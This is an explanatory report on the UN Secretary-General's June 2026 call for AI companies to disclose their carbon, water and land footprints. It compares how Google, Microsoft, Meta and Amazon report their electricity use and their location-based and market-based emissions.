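# AI companies' environmental disclosures and the UN Secretary-General's June 2026 demand for transparency

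## What did Guterres ask AI companies to disclose?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative on 23 June 2026 in a speech at London Climate Action Week, a yearly meeting of policymakers, company executives and campaign groups. He wants every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, and to commit to renewable power for every data centre by 2030.

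AI systems run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use electricity around the clock and need constant cooling, often with water. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a UN University report (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), estimated that the world's data centres used more electricity in 2025 than all but ten countries, and that AI accounted for about a fifth of that use. Governments and the towns that host data centres have pressed AI companies for more openness and more standardised reporting, according to *It is time to come clean*, an Associated Press account of the speech (St. John, 2026).

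AI companies already publish environmental figures, but largely on terms they choose. The problem is usually how they set the boundary. A footprint is the total carbon, water or land attributed to an activity within a stated boundary. A company that counts only the water evaporating from its own cooling towers will report a smaller number than one that also counts the water its power suppliers use, yet both can call the result a water footprint. To judge whether a company has met Guterres's demand, it helps to know exactly what he asked for and how much he left for others to decide.

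### Units, companies and scopes

Electricity use is measured in watt-hours. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 10-watt LED bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. The megawatt-hour (MWh), gigawatt-hour (GWh) and terawatt-hour (TWh) are each a thousand times larger than the unit before. Estimates for a short text answer from a chatbot are below one watt-hour. Training a large model takes gigawatt-hours, and a big cloud company uses terawatt-hours a year.

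News stories often give the size of a data centre in megawatts, which is its capacity. A 100-megawatt site running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 876 GWh, or just under 0.9 TWh. Few sites run at full capacity all year, so capacity alone doesn't show how much electricity a site uses.

The phrase "AI company" covers two lines of business. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models and offer them to users. Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run data centres and rent out the computing inside them. A developer that rents its computing depends on the provider for electricity figures, because the provider has the meters. The provider also runs plenty of non-AI work in the same buildings. Many companies lease data centres from a landlord, which often operates them and may own the meters and hold the power contracts.

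Training means building a model by processing enormous quantities of text, images or other data on specialised chips, for days or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A training run has a beginning and an end, so a developer can give a single figure for the energy it used. Inference uses little energy per request but continues for as long as the model is in service, and Aczel and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of all the energy that AI uses. On that estimate, a developer that fully disclosed its training energy but not its inference energy would leave out most of the total.

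Companies measure their greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect, and divide the total into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from fuel that the company burns itself, such as diesel in backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, which for a data centre is mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of the value chain, including the manufacture of chips and servers, the concrete and steel in new buildings, and the services of other firms.

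The same emissions can fall under different scopes for different companies. When a developer rents servers from a cloud provider, the emissions from powering them fall under the provider's Scope 2 and usually the developer's Scope 3. A developer with no buildings of its own could therefore accurately report tiny Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, but readers would learn almost nothing from those figures about the footprint of its models.

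### The passage in the speech

In *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week*, Guterres (2026) listed seven steps to address what he described as twin crises of climate and energy. The third step concerned AI data centres. He described what AI could do for medicine, education and the climate, then its demand for land, water and power. He said communities are "often left in the dark" about the infrastructure being built around them.

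Guterres asked each major AI company to measure and publish "the full environmental impact of its systems", naming their carbon, water and land footprints. In the same sentence, he asked for a commitment to run every data centre on renewable power by 2030. A company could meet either request without meeting the other.

Guterres did not define "every major AI company". He gave no threshold for revenue, users or computing power, and no list of names. The sensible reading includes both AI developers and large cloud providers, since full disclosure would need the cloud providers' meter readings and the developers' knowledge of which model did what.

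The phrase "its systems" could mean a single model, a product such as a chatbot, or all the computing that a company devotes to AI. Any of these would be narrower than the company-wide totals normally given in a yearly sustainability report, which reveal little about AI if the company also delivers parcels or sells telephones. But the grievance that Guterres gave as his reason calls for figures for individual sites. A town beside a data centre needs to know how much water and power that site uses, not the average for a chatbot request.

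Taken literally, "full" covers chip manufacturing and building construction, so it includes Scope 3 emissions as well as Scopes 1 and 2. It also covers the water used by power stations as well as the water used in cooling towers. Land is harder to define. Guterres complained that data centres take up land in places that see few of the benefits, which suggests he meant the sites themselves, but a land footprint can also include the mines, reservoirs and solar farms that help supply the electricity.

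Guterres's request on power was only that companies commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. A company can therefore comply now by making the promise publicly, and nobody will know until 2030 whether it kept it. "Every data centre" includes leased ones on any ordinary reading. "Renewable" usually excludes nuclear power. This is awkward for the industry because many AI firms are turning to gas or promoting nuclear for new projects, according to a Reuters report on the speech carried by Malay Mail (2026). Guterres did not say whether a company may buy renewable electricity generated anywhere to match its annual use, or whether the clean power must reach the same grid in the same hour the company uses it.

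Guterres set a 2030 deadline for the power target but none for disclosure. He also didn't specify a reporting format, what the footprints should cover, or who would verify them. The Initiative is voluntary, and the UN announced it without asking the industry for input, according to a UN official cited in Schonhardt (2026), *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels*.

The gap that does the most damage is electricity. The sentence lists carbon, water and land, and leaves out the quantity from which anyone would calculate most of all three. For the part of a footprint that comes from power generation, the arithmetic is a single multiplication:

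footprint = electricity used × footprint per kilowatt-hour

The second factor, intensity, is measured in grams of CO₂e, litres of water or square centimetres of land per kilowatt-hour, and it varies with the mix of power stations on the grid. If a company reports a million tonnes of CO₂e from its electricity, it used 2 TWh if its grid emits 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 10 TWh if its grid emits 100 grams. An outsider who has only the tonnes cannot tell how much electricity the company used or check its calculation.

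Guterres may have assumed that the disclosures would include electricity use, since a company cannot calculate its carbon footprint without knowing it, and Schonhardt did describe the Initiative as covering land, water and energy. But a company could meet the request as Guterres worded it by publishing the three footprints without its electricity use.

Guterres proposed voluntary action for AI, and he was less specific about it than about methane in the same speech. He launched a call to action on methane that singled out three sectors, and he asked governments to set a standard of near-zero methane emissions for oil and gas. He said that "voluntary action is no longer enough" because companies and governments had responded to only 12 per cent of the alerts from the UN's methane monitoring system.

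### The detail in the UN University report

United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), a press release from the day of the speech, traces the announcement to the recommendations in the report by Aczel and colleagues, which the university had published on 3 June. The release also gives the Initiative's purpose as making impacts public and comparable across companies, though Guterres did not use the word "comparable" in the passage. The recommendations are therefore the best available guide to what the Initiative might become. However, they are the advice of six authors, and Guterres did not adopt them in the speech, so a company could ignore them without going against anything he said.

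Aczel and colleagues ask for more specific disclosure than the speech did. Transparency, the first of their six principles for responsible AI, means standardised, comparable disclosure of energy use and the resulting carbon, water and land footprints. Electricity, which the speech did not mention, comes first in their list. They ask AI developers and service providers to publish figures in standard units, using the same methods across models, tasks and regions, so that others can verify and compare the results. They also suggest public dashboards, partly to discourage companies from releasing only the flattering numbers.

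They want providers to report training, deployment and task-level inference separately. Deployment probably means running a model as a service, including all the machines this keeps busy, while task-level inference is the energy used for one kind of job, such as answering a question in text or generating an image. The split matters because energy use varies so much between jobs. They estimate that a typical image takes about 60 times as much energy as a short text answer, so an average over all requests would shift whenever users' habits changed, even if the technology stayed the same.

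They also ask for every footprint in two versions, one location-based and one at the global average. The location-based version uses the electricity mix of the place where the computing happened. The other version applies the average intensity of the world's electricity to the same kilowatt-hours. Brazil shows why anyone would want the pair. Hydropower dominates its grid, so the carbon footprint of a Brazilian kilowatt-hour is 77 per cent below the world average, while its water and land footprints are nearly triple. With both versions side by side, a reader can see how much of a company's result comes from its machines and how much from its address. (Company carbon accounts use a different pair. There the alternative to a location-based figure is a market-based one, which takes into account the company's contracts and certificates for clean power.)

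Brazil also illustrates a tension within Guterres's demand. Because hydropower is renewable, a company that moved its computing to a grid like Brazil's would come closer to his 2030 target and cut its carbon footprint, but its water and land footprints would grow. Aczel and colleagues note more generally that low-carbon electricity does not necessarily have a low water or land footprint. This is a good reason to ask for all three footprints and not to treat the renewable commitment as a substitute for any of them.

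The report is narrower than the speech in one respect, because it calculates only the footprints of the electricity that AI uses. It leaves out cooling practices at data centres, the mining of minerals and the disposal of old hardware, though it states that policy should deal with those too. Its water footprint therefore counts only indirect water, which is the water used to generate electricity, and its land footprint covers energy infrastructure, reservoirs and fuel extraction. A company could follow the report's method exactly and publish nothing about the water it takes from the local supply, which is what neighbours tend to be angry about. Disclosing the "full" impact would require data on the site as well as the electricity.

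A larger difference is that the Initiative borrowed the subject of the paper's recommendations but did not make disclosure mandatory. The paper lists "mandatory and comparable disclosure" among the steps for putting its principles into practice. It also recommends that governments treat environmental reporting on AI as routine and that standards bodies agree on the methods.

### Before and after June 2026

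The part of the demand about power was almost a year old. In New York on 22 July 2025, Guterres had called on every major technology firm to run all its data centres on 100 per cent renewables by 2030, and had added that the sector, along with other industries, must use water sustainably in cooling. United Nations' *A MOMENT OF OPPORTUNITY* (2025), the text of that address, contains no request for companies to publish anything. Disclosure and land were new in the London demand. It omitted "100 per cent", though "every data centre" seems to mean the same thing.

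Guterres repeated the call through the summer. On 6 July 2026, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he made it to governments in Geneva in nearly the same words and added: "A few companies have taken first steps." He didn't name them or describe the steps. Eleven days later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Guterres (2026), in *Secretary-General*, asked again for the full environmental footprint of AI systems. This time he also mentioned energy, saying that AI's growing demands for energy, water and land "must be brought into the open". He said that several countries, led by China, already require data centres to use more renewable power each year, and he asked other governments to do the same.

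Guterres said in London that he was "proposing" the Initiative, while the UN University and Reuters both wrote that he had launched it. Judging by the following months, "proposing" was more accurate. United Nations' *Special Address by the Secretary-General on the Global Response* (2026), the UN's web page about the speech, has no criteria for companies to meet, no list of signatories and no portal for submitting data. On AI, it refers readers to the UN University report. Searches of the web and news coverage for the Initiative's name, up to December 2026, found none of these either. Most of the results dated from June and July, so the searches may have missed a later, less publicized document.

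The companies seem to have said little in response. The Associated Press and Reuters reports on the speech included no reply from any of them. OneStop ESG, a sustainability website and a fairly weak source, wrote in July that no AI company had yet agreed to the targets. The sustainability reports published in the summer of 2026 cover 2025 or the companies' 2025 financial years, so they do not count as answers. A report covering the full year of the speech is unlikely to appear before 2027.

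The subject reached COP31, the UN's annual climate conference, which Türkiye hosted in Antalya in November 2026. The hosts had announced in September that AI's climate footprint would be a priority (CNA, *COP31 host says AI climate footprint to be a summit priority*, 2026). This resulted in a separate document, the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge. *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, dates the pledge's launch to 28 October. *COP31 rallies for sustainable AI development* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference presidency and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, officially launched it in mid-November with a first coalition of governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups.

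COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* overlaps with the Initiative but does not continue it. Its signatories say they want AI to be "sustainably powered, efficiently designed, transparently measured and available to all". The preamble covers electricity, water, land and critical materials, a longer list than the one in London, and recognises a need to develop common methods of measurement step by step. It cites several earlier UN declarations and resolutions, but not the Initiative. The pledge's objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations", and its implementation is subject to national law, including law on disclosure.

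Companies were free to sign the COP31 pledge from Antalya, which was softer than Guterres's request. A bdnews24.com headline from 17 November reads *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Those are largely the companies Guterres had in mind, so the pledge has made little progress where it would matter most.

It is also unclear who will press the matter next. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, as Wright (2026) notes in *No more hidden costs*. The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, following the one in Geneva, is due in New York in May 2027, according to UNOG Newsroom's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. It would be an obvious place for a new Secretary-General to revive the Initiative or let it lapse.

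### A checklist for the public record

There are no official criteria for meeting the demand, so this report uses the eight questions below as a test. The first five are based on a plain reading of the speech. The last three come mostly from the UN University report and are about whether an outsider could check the answers.

1. Does the company publish figures for its AI systems, or only for the company as a whole?
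2. Does its carbon figure cover Scopes 1, 2 and 3, including chips, buildings and rented computing?
3. Does its water figure include both the water that its sites use and the indirect water behind its electricity?
4. Does it publish a land footprint, and does that mean the sites, the energy supply or both?
5. Has it promised renewable power for every data centre by 2030, leased ones included, and what does it count as renewable?
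6. Does it publish the electricity use from which it calculated the footprints?
7. Does it separate training from inference, and one kind of task or one location from another?
8. Does it state its boundary and method in standard units, and has anyone outside the company verified the result?

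## How much electricity do the cloud companies report, and how much of it is for AI?

Google, Microsoft and Meta each publish a company-wide electricity total, and their latest figures add up to roughly 105 TWh a year. Amazon, which owns the largest cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has not published a total. None of the four reports how much of its electricity goes to AI.

| Company | Latest total | Growth on the year before | Period |
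|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 43.6 TWh | 37% | January to December 2025 |
| Microsoft | 37.0 TWh | 24% | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Meta | about 24.9 TWh (calculated from the 2024 total) | 35% | January to December 2025 |
| Amazon | not published | possibly 35% | January to December 2025 |

### The totals, company by company

Google used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, and its data centres accounted for more than 97 per cent of that, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). The data centres used more electricity that year than Denmark did. Use across the whole company rose 37 per cent, after a 27 per cent rise the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts the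 increase for the data centres alone at 38.4 per cent, or 11.8 TWh. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Google's figures gives a slightly higher total of 44.0 TWh because it counts fuel and purchased heat as well as electricity.

Microsoft's 37.0 TWh comes from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Microsoft published the figure in July 2026, but it covers the year to June 2025, an earlier period than Google's. If Microsoft's use kept growing at 24 per cent a year, the company used about 41 TWh in calendar 2025, and most of its apparent gap with Google is due to the difference in dates. Microsoft's electricity use has also grown faster than its revenue, rising from 75 MWh per million dollars of revenue in the year to June 2020 to 131 MWh in the year to June 2025.

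Meta runs data centres mainly for its own services, such as Facebook and Instagram. It published its 2026 report on 19 November, months after the others. Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, and Clancy (2026), in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, both reported that Meta's electricity use rose 35 per cent in 2025, which Clancy attributed to new data centres. Growth in 2024 was only 20 per cent. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) lists the 2024 total as 18.4 TWh, so a 35 per cent rise would bring the 2025 total to about 24.9 TWh, unless Meta has since revised the 2024 figure.

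Amazon's electricity use is harder to determine. *Big tech counts the energy costs of AI* (New Energy World, 2026) reports that the company's electricity demand rose 35 per cent in 2025. That figure may refer to emissions from electricity, since ESG Dive reported a 34 per cent rise in Amazon's Scope 2 emissions. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show how much electricity Amazon uses. A 35 per cent rise could be from 20 TWh to 27 TWh or from 40 TWh to 54 TWh.

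Amazon does not publish its total electricity consumption, though it almost certainly has the figure. According to AWS, Amazon matched 100 per cent of the electricity it consumed in 2025 with renewable sources, a percentage that cannot be calculated without the total. In Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, said that every company building data centres should disclose its environmental footprint. In the same article, the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam ranked the four companies on transparency. He put Meta first and Amazon last, because Amazon provides the fewest metrics and leaves out its electricity consumption. If Amazon did publish a total, it would still need to break it down, since the figure would include warehouses and electric delivery vans.

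According to Axios, these four companies hold about two thirds of the data-centre power capacity of the fifteen firms ranked by Jefferies, a financial firm. Oracle, CoreWeave and the big Chinese cloud providers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, also rent out computing for AI, and most of the electricity they use is not included in the totals above.

The three published totals grew faster than the industry's total. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimated that demand from all data centres rose 17 per cent in 2025. Some of the difference probably comes from customers moving work from their own server rooms to the cloud, which raises a cloud provider's total more than the world's.

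### Whose electricity is it?

A company's electricity total depends on which buildings it counts and which machines inside them. Google, Microsoft and Meta all follow the operational control approach in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard rulebook for company emissions. A company using this approach counts all the emissions from operations it controls, whoever owns the building, and it usually counts electricity the same way.

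This works well for a data centre that one company owns and runs. In a leased data centre, the tenant often operates the servers while the landlord operates the cooling, power supply and lighting, which make up the overhead.

Google and Meta treat that overhead differently. According to Ernst & Young, Google's Scope 2 covers the electricity for its own computing equipment in leased data centres. Google puts the overhead at colocation sites, where a landlord houses its tenants' machines, into Scope 3. Meta moved the overhead at its leased data centres from Scope 3 into Scope 2 in its accounts for 2023, although the methodology pages of its index still list it under Scope 3. If each company leased a building where the servers used 100 GWh and the overhead was 30 GWh, Meta would report 130 GWh and Google 100 GWh, assuming their electricity totals follow their emissions accounts.

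For Google, this overhead appears small. The company reported 555,000 tonnes of CO₂e in the Scope 3 category that includes it. At the location-based average for all Google's electricity, about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, that corresponds to roughly 1.6 TWh, or less than 4 per cent of the company's reported electricity total. This rough estimate is too low if Google calculated those tonnes after subtracting clean-power contracts.

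Rented computing creates a bigger uncertainty, because the electricity it uses is normally counted in the cloud provider's total. Microsoft's 37.0 TWh therefore includes electricity used to run computing for outside AI developers as well as its own products, and the fact sheet does not break down the total by customer.

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company had been signing cloud deals to get more computing running in 2026, because much of the capacity it is building will not be ready until 2027 or later, Computer Weekly reported. The cloud providers will normally report the electricity used under those deals, so Meta's reported total could grow more slowly than the electricity its AI uses.

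New forms of ownership further complicate reporting. In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop and own a data centre campus in El Paso, Texas. Under operational control, Meta's total includes the campus if Meta runs it, however the partners divide the ownership. But a disclosure limited to "owned" data centres, like Microsoft's most detailed table, could leave such a site out.

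### Microsoft's electricity by location

Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet is its first to list the electricity and water its data centres use in each of 29 locations. De Vries-Gao told Axios that the new figures were "a significant improvement in transparency". Microsoft's largest location is Boydton, a small town in Virginia, where its data centres used 3.1 TWh in the year to June 2025, an average of about 355 megawatts. Des Moines, Iowa, was second with 2.2 TWh, and Dublin, the largest location outside the United States, used 1.3 TWh. A location can be a whole metropolitan area, so some entries probably combine several sites.

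The 29 locations account for 15.9 TWh, or 43 per cent of the company's electricity use, and the other 21.1 TWh is used elsewhere. S&P Global (2026) found the same percentage in an analysis of Microsoft's power use.

The table covers only data centres that Microsoft owns and operates, which explains most of the gap. Microsoft also left out some small owned locations, but it states that these account for less than 1 per cent of the electricity used by its owned data centres, or at most about 0.16 TWh. It also excluded commissioning (testing a new data centre's equipment before it goes into service) and gave no figure for it. The gap must also include electricity used by offices, laboratories and leased data centres, which the company-wide total covers.

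Leased data centres probably account for most of this electricity. Google uses about 1 TWh outside its data centres, and Meta's offices used less than 0.4 TWh in 2024. If Microsoft's offices and laboratories used as much as 2 TWh, roughly 19 TWh would remain for leased data centres and commissioning. On that assumption, Microsoft uses more electricity in data centres it leases than in those it owns. S&P Global also describes leasing from outside firms as a growing part of Microsoft's strategy. But the fact sheet gives no separate figures for leased data centres or offices, so nobody outside the company can calculate the leased share accurately.

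The fact sheet also divides the company-wide total into four regions, which shows roughly where the missing electricity is. The next table compares those regional totals with the listed locations. It counts Australia and New Zealand as part of Asia, and Mexico as part of Latin America.

| Region | All Microsoft electricity | Listed owned data centres | Not listed | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
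| North America | 20.9 TWh | 11.7 TWh | 9.2 TWh | 56% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 TWh | 3.5 TWh | 6.4 TWh | 36% |
| Asia | 5.5 TWh | 0.7 TWh | 4.8 TWh | 13% |
| Latin America | 0.7 TWh | under 0.1 TWh | 0.7 TWh | 1% |

Microsoft's new disclosure of electricity use by location is fairly good for the United States and poor for almost everywhere else. It lists no locations in Britain, France, Germany, India or Japan, though Microsoft sells cloud services from data centres in all five countries.

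Meta reports its electricity use in more detail than this. Its index for 2024 gives a separate figure for each of 18 owned data centres, which together use 81 per cent of its electricity. The rest is divided into totals for leased data centres (17 per cent), offices (2 per cent) and small facilities such as warehouses and network sites (under 1 per cent). However, the index combines all the leased data centres into one figure and does not give their locations. That figure grew from 1.1 TWh in 2022 to 3.1 TWh in 2024, although some of the increase may come from the change in how Meta counts overhead.

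The amount of outside checking also varies between figures. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's company-wide total, and Ernst & Young reviewed Google's. Both gave limited assurance, which means they found no sign of a serious error but did much less testing than a full audit would require. Deloitte's review did not cover the regional and location figures. Some of the electricity figures also include estimates. Where Microsoft lacks meter readings or bills, it extrapolates from a site's capacity in megawatts, while Google extrapolates from floor area.

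### Why nobody knows the AI share

Microsoft's fact sheet divides electricity by region and location, Meta's index divides it by building, and Google's reviewed figures contain one total for energy. None of them lists AI separately or distinguishes training from inference. For electricity, the answer to the first question in this report's checklist is therefore "only for the company as a whole".

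Google has published an energy figure for AI, but only for the median text request to its Gemini app. Google describes the figure as a point-in-time analysis that no independent party has verified. Estimating a total from it would require knowing the number and mix of requests, and that total would still exclude training and the AI in Google's other products.

Growth in electricity use is a poor measure of how much electricity goes to AI. Executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all named the expansion of AI data centres as the main reason for their rising emissions, according to Clancy, but some of the extra 11.8 TWh at Google's data centres went to ordinary cloud customers and video. And AI already accounted for some of the 30.7 TWh that the data centres used the year before.

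Worldwide estimates do not show how much of a cloud company's electricity goes to AI either. Aczel and colleagues put AI at about a fifth of all data-centre electricity, but that average includes banks, hospitals and government departments that run few AI systems. The share is likely to be much higher at a company that builds and sells AI. The IEA estimates demand separately for "AI-focused" data centres and found that it grew faster than the 17 per cent for data centres overall. But that category covers whole buildings, so it includes any other work done in AI-focused data centres and leaves out AI work done in ordinary ones.

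The companies could calculate a share themselves, but they would have to decide how to divide equipment that AI and other work have in common. Imagine a data centre that uses 100 GWh a year. Specialised AI chips take 50 GWh, ordinary servers take 30 GWh, and storage, networking and cooling take the other 20 GWh. Here are three defensible answers to the question of how much is for AI:

- Counting only the AI chips gives 50 per cent.
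- Dividing the shared 20 GWh in proportion to the electricity used by AI chips and ordinary servers gives 62.5 per cent.
- If a third of the ordinary servers' electricity goes on preparing data for the AI chips, moving that part to the AI side as well gives 75 per cent.

The metered electricity total is the same whichever rule is used to divide it between AI and other uses. An accountant would call this an allocation problem, because AI's share can't be calculated until someone chooses a rule.

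The share of electricity attributed to AI also depends on what counts as AI. Chatbots do, but companies also use machine learning to rank search results, choose advertisements and recommend videos, and did so long before the current boom. A company could define AI narrowly to report a small footprint, or might define it broadly to impress investors.

Separating training from inference has the same difficulty, because the same chips can do both. A developer might use a group of chips to answer requests during the day and to train a model at night, when demand is lower. It then has to decide how to classify the electricity the chips use while idle. Some tasks belong to both categories. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model produces huge numbers of trial answers and the developer adjusts it according to how good they are. Producing the answers is computationally inference,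 but its purpose is training. A cloud provider may know only that a customer rented a thousand chips for a week, not what the customer did with them.

These difficulties are not a good reason to publish nothing. Cloud providers already record who rents which chips and for how long, because they bill for them. They could report the electricity used by AI chips and by shared equipment on separate lines, and state the rule for any split they make. Readers who preferred a different rule could then apply it. A developer knows which of its jobs were training runs, so it could report training and inference separately even where its landlord or cloud provider could not. The numbers would depend partly on arbitrary choices, but so do the Scope 3 emissions figures that companies publish every year.

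### What PUE measures

The electricity figure that companies are happiest to publish is a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy that reaches its computing equipment

A perfect power usage effectiveness (PUE) score is 1.0, which would mean every kilowatt-hour went into servers, storage and networking. At 1.5, for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment, a data centre uses another half a kilowatt-hour on cooling, power losses and lighting.

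The big companies report good power usage effectiveness (PUE). Google reported an average of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025, Meta reported 1.08 for 2024 and AWS reported 1.14 for 2025. Microsoft's fact sheet has no table for PUE. Some companies also report PUE by location, though AWS (2026), in a fact sheet about California, does so only for the data centres it operates. That limit matters here too, because a leased building may be less efficient than one the company designed for itself.

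AWS and Google each report a better score than the industry average, but the averages they use are far apart. AWS compares its 1.14 with an average of 1.25 for the public cloud industry. Google says it uses 83 per cent less overhead energy than the industry average, which implies an average PUE of about 1.53.

PUE is useful for judging how well a data centre's building is designed and run, but it doesn't measure total electricity use because it is a ratio. A small data centre whose computers use 10 GWh a year, with a poor PUE of 1.5, uses 15 GWh in total. A giant one whose computers use 1,000 GWh, with an excellent PUE of 1.09, uses 1,090 GWh, which is more than 70 times as much despite the better score. Amazon can therefore publish its PUE every year without revealing how much electricity it uses.

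Google can save little more electricity by reducing overhead in its data centres. If a PUE of 1.09 applied to all of them, overhead would account for about 3.5 TWh of the 42.5 TWh they use. Eliminating all of that overhead, which is physically impossible, would save less than a third of the electricity use its data centres added in 2025. Nearly all the electricity now goes to computing equipment, and PUE does not measure how efficient that computing is, since it counts idle servers as computing equipment along with those doing useful work.

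The ratio can get worse when a data centre uses less electricity to do the same work. Suppose the computers use 100 GWh and the overhead is 10 GWh, for a PUE of 1.10. If the operator then installs chips that do the same work with 80 GWh, and the overhead stays the same, total use falls by 18 per cent, from 110 GWh to 90 GWh, but the PUE rises to 1.125.

Better chips and software save electricity, and the IEA found that the power used for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. But more people are using AI, and for more demanding work, such as running agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The IEA expects electricity use to double by 2030 across all data centres and to triple at AI-focused ones.

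## What do the carbon figures count, and how near is renewable power for every data centre?

Google reported two totals for the emissions from its electricity in 2025, following the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which asks companies for two versions of Scope 2. The location-based total was 15.15 million tonnes of CO₂e. The market-based total for the same electricity, which also reflects Google's clean-power contracts and certificates, was 2.82 million tonnes. Google matched 100 per cent of its annual electricity use with renewable power, but only about 65 per cent of the electricity in its data centres was carbon-free in the hour they used it.

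### One data centre, two carbon totals

A data centre that uses 100 GWh of electricity a year, on a grid that emits an average of 400 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour, has location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes a year. That figure is the electricity used multiplied by the grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour, so the operator's contracts do not affect it.

For the market-based figure, the operator works out how much of the 100 GWh it can claim as clean. Suppose it has a long-term contract, called a power purchase agreement (PPA), to buy the output of a new solar farm that generates 60 GWh a year. It also buys certificates for 30 GWh from an old hydroelectric dam. Each certificate is a tradable record that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable power, and the dam's owner can sell it "unbundled", meaning separately from the electricity. The operator counts these 90 GWh as having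 no emissions. The other 10 GWh, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, come to 4,000 tonnes.

The solar contract may well have helped get the solar farm built. The dam would have generated the same power anyway, but its certificates still reduced the operator's market-based total by 12,000 tonnes.

For the last 10 GWh, the operator shouldn't use a grid average that includes wind farms whose output other customers have already claimed, because two customers would then count the same clean power. It should instead use a residual mix factor, which is the average for the electricity that nobody has claimed. Google and Microsoft use residual factors in Europe and mostly ordinary grid averages elsewhere, while Amazon also uses a partial residual factor in the United States. In the methodology that Ernst & Young reviewed, Google acknowledges that double counting may occur outside Europe.

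The table gives the four companies' emissions in millions of tonnes of CO₂e.

| Company and period | Scope 1 | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 0.09 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 15.95 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 0.17 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 18.24 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 15.41 | 21.82 | 3.74 | about 61.7 (calculated) |
| Meta, 2025 | under 0.1 | about 8.2 (calculated) | probably near zero | about 11.9 (calculated) |

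Meta's gap is the most extreme. Its *2025 Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025) gives Scope 2 emissions for 2024 as 5.97 million tonnes location-based and 1,358 tonnes market-based, a ratio of about 4,400 to one. The 8.2 million tonnes in the table is based on the assumption that the 38 per cent rise in electricity emissions Clancy reported for 2025 is location-based.

The four companies' electricity emissions total about 57 million tonnes by the location-based method and 9 million by the market-based one, though Microsoft's reporting year ended six months before the others'. Guterres asked for a carbon footprint without specifying a method, so a company could comply by reporting only the lower figure.

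Location-based figures are better for comparing the demand that companies' computing places on the power system. They can also help to estimate undisclosed electricity use. Amazon withholds its electricity total, but its location-based emissions appear in a footnote to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed, and nowhere else. Emissions averaged about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour for Google's electricity and about 325 for Microsoft's. If Amazon's average was between 300 and 400 grams, it used between 55 and 73 TWh, more than any of the other three companies.

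The location-based method gives a company almost no credit for paying for new clean power. If two companies run identical data centres on the same grid and only one has financed a wind farm, both report the same emissions. This weakness is why the market-based figure exists.

Critics object to how companies use market-based figures. Computer Weekly, covering the Kairos Fellowship's analysis of Google's 2024 figures, quoted the complaint that Google used clean energy purchased elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". Google publishes both market-based and location-based figures, so the complaint applies more to its publicity than to its accounts. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026), Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, announced that operational emissions had fallen by 2 per cent in 2025 while electricity demand rose by 37 per cent. She wrote that such results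 proved the company could decouple its growth from its carbon footprint. The 2 per cent fall is market-based, and her post didn't mention the 15.15 million tonnes.

### Why Microsoft's figure rose tenfold

Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose from 0.26 million tonnes to 2.71 million in the year to June 2025, an increase of 945 per cent. Its location-based emissions rose only 21 per cent, from 9.96 million tonnes to 12.03 million, slightly less than the rise in its electricity use.

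The difference arose mainly because Microsoft stopped counting certain certificates. In February 2025 it stopped buying "spot" certificates, which it defines as unbundled certificates bought under short-term agreements outside its contracts with utilities. It then left them out of its accounts for the whole financial year. If the operator of the invented data centre stopped counting the dam's certificates, its market-based emissions would likewise rise from 4,000 tonnes to 16,000, even though the grid's power stations ran as before.

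Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes the certificates the company dropped as "non-additional", because they did not bring new power to the grid. Microsoft wants to spend the money on contracts that do. In Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals*, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, accepted that the decision would raise reported emissions in the near term.

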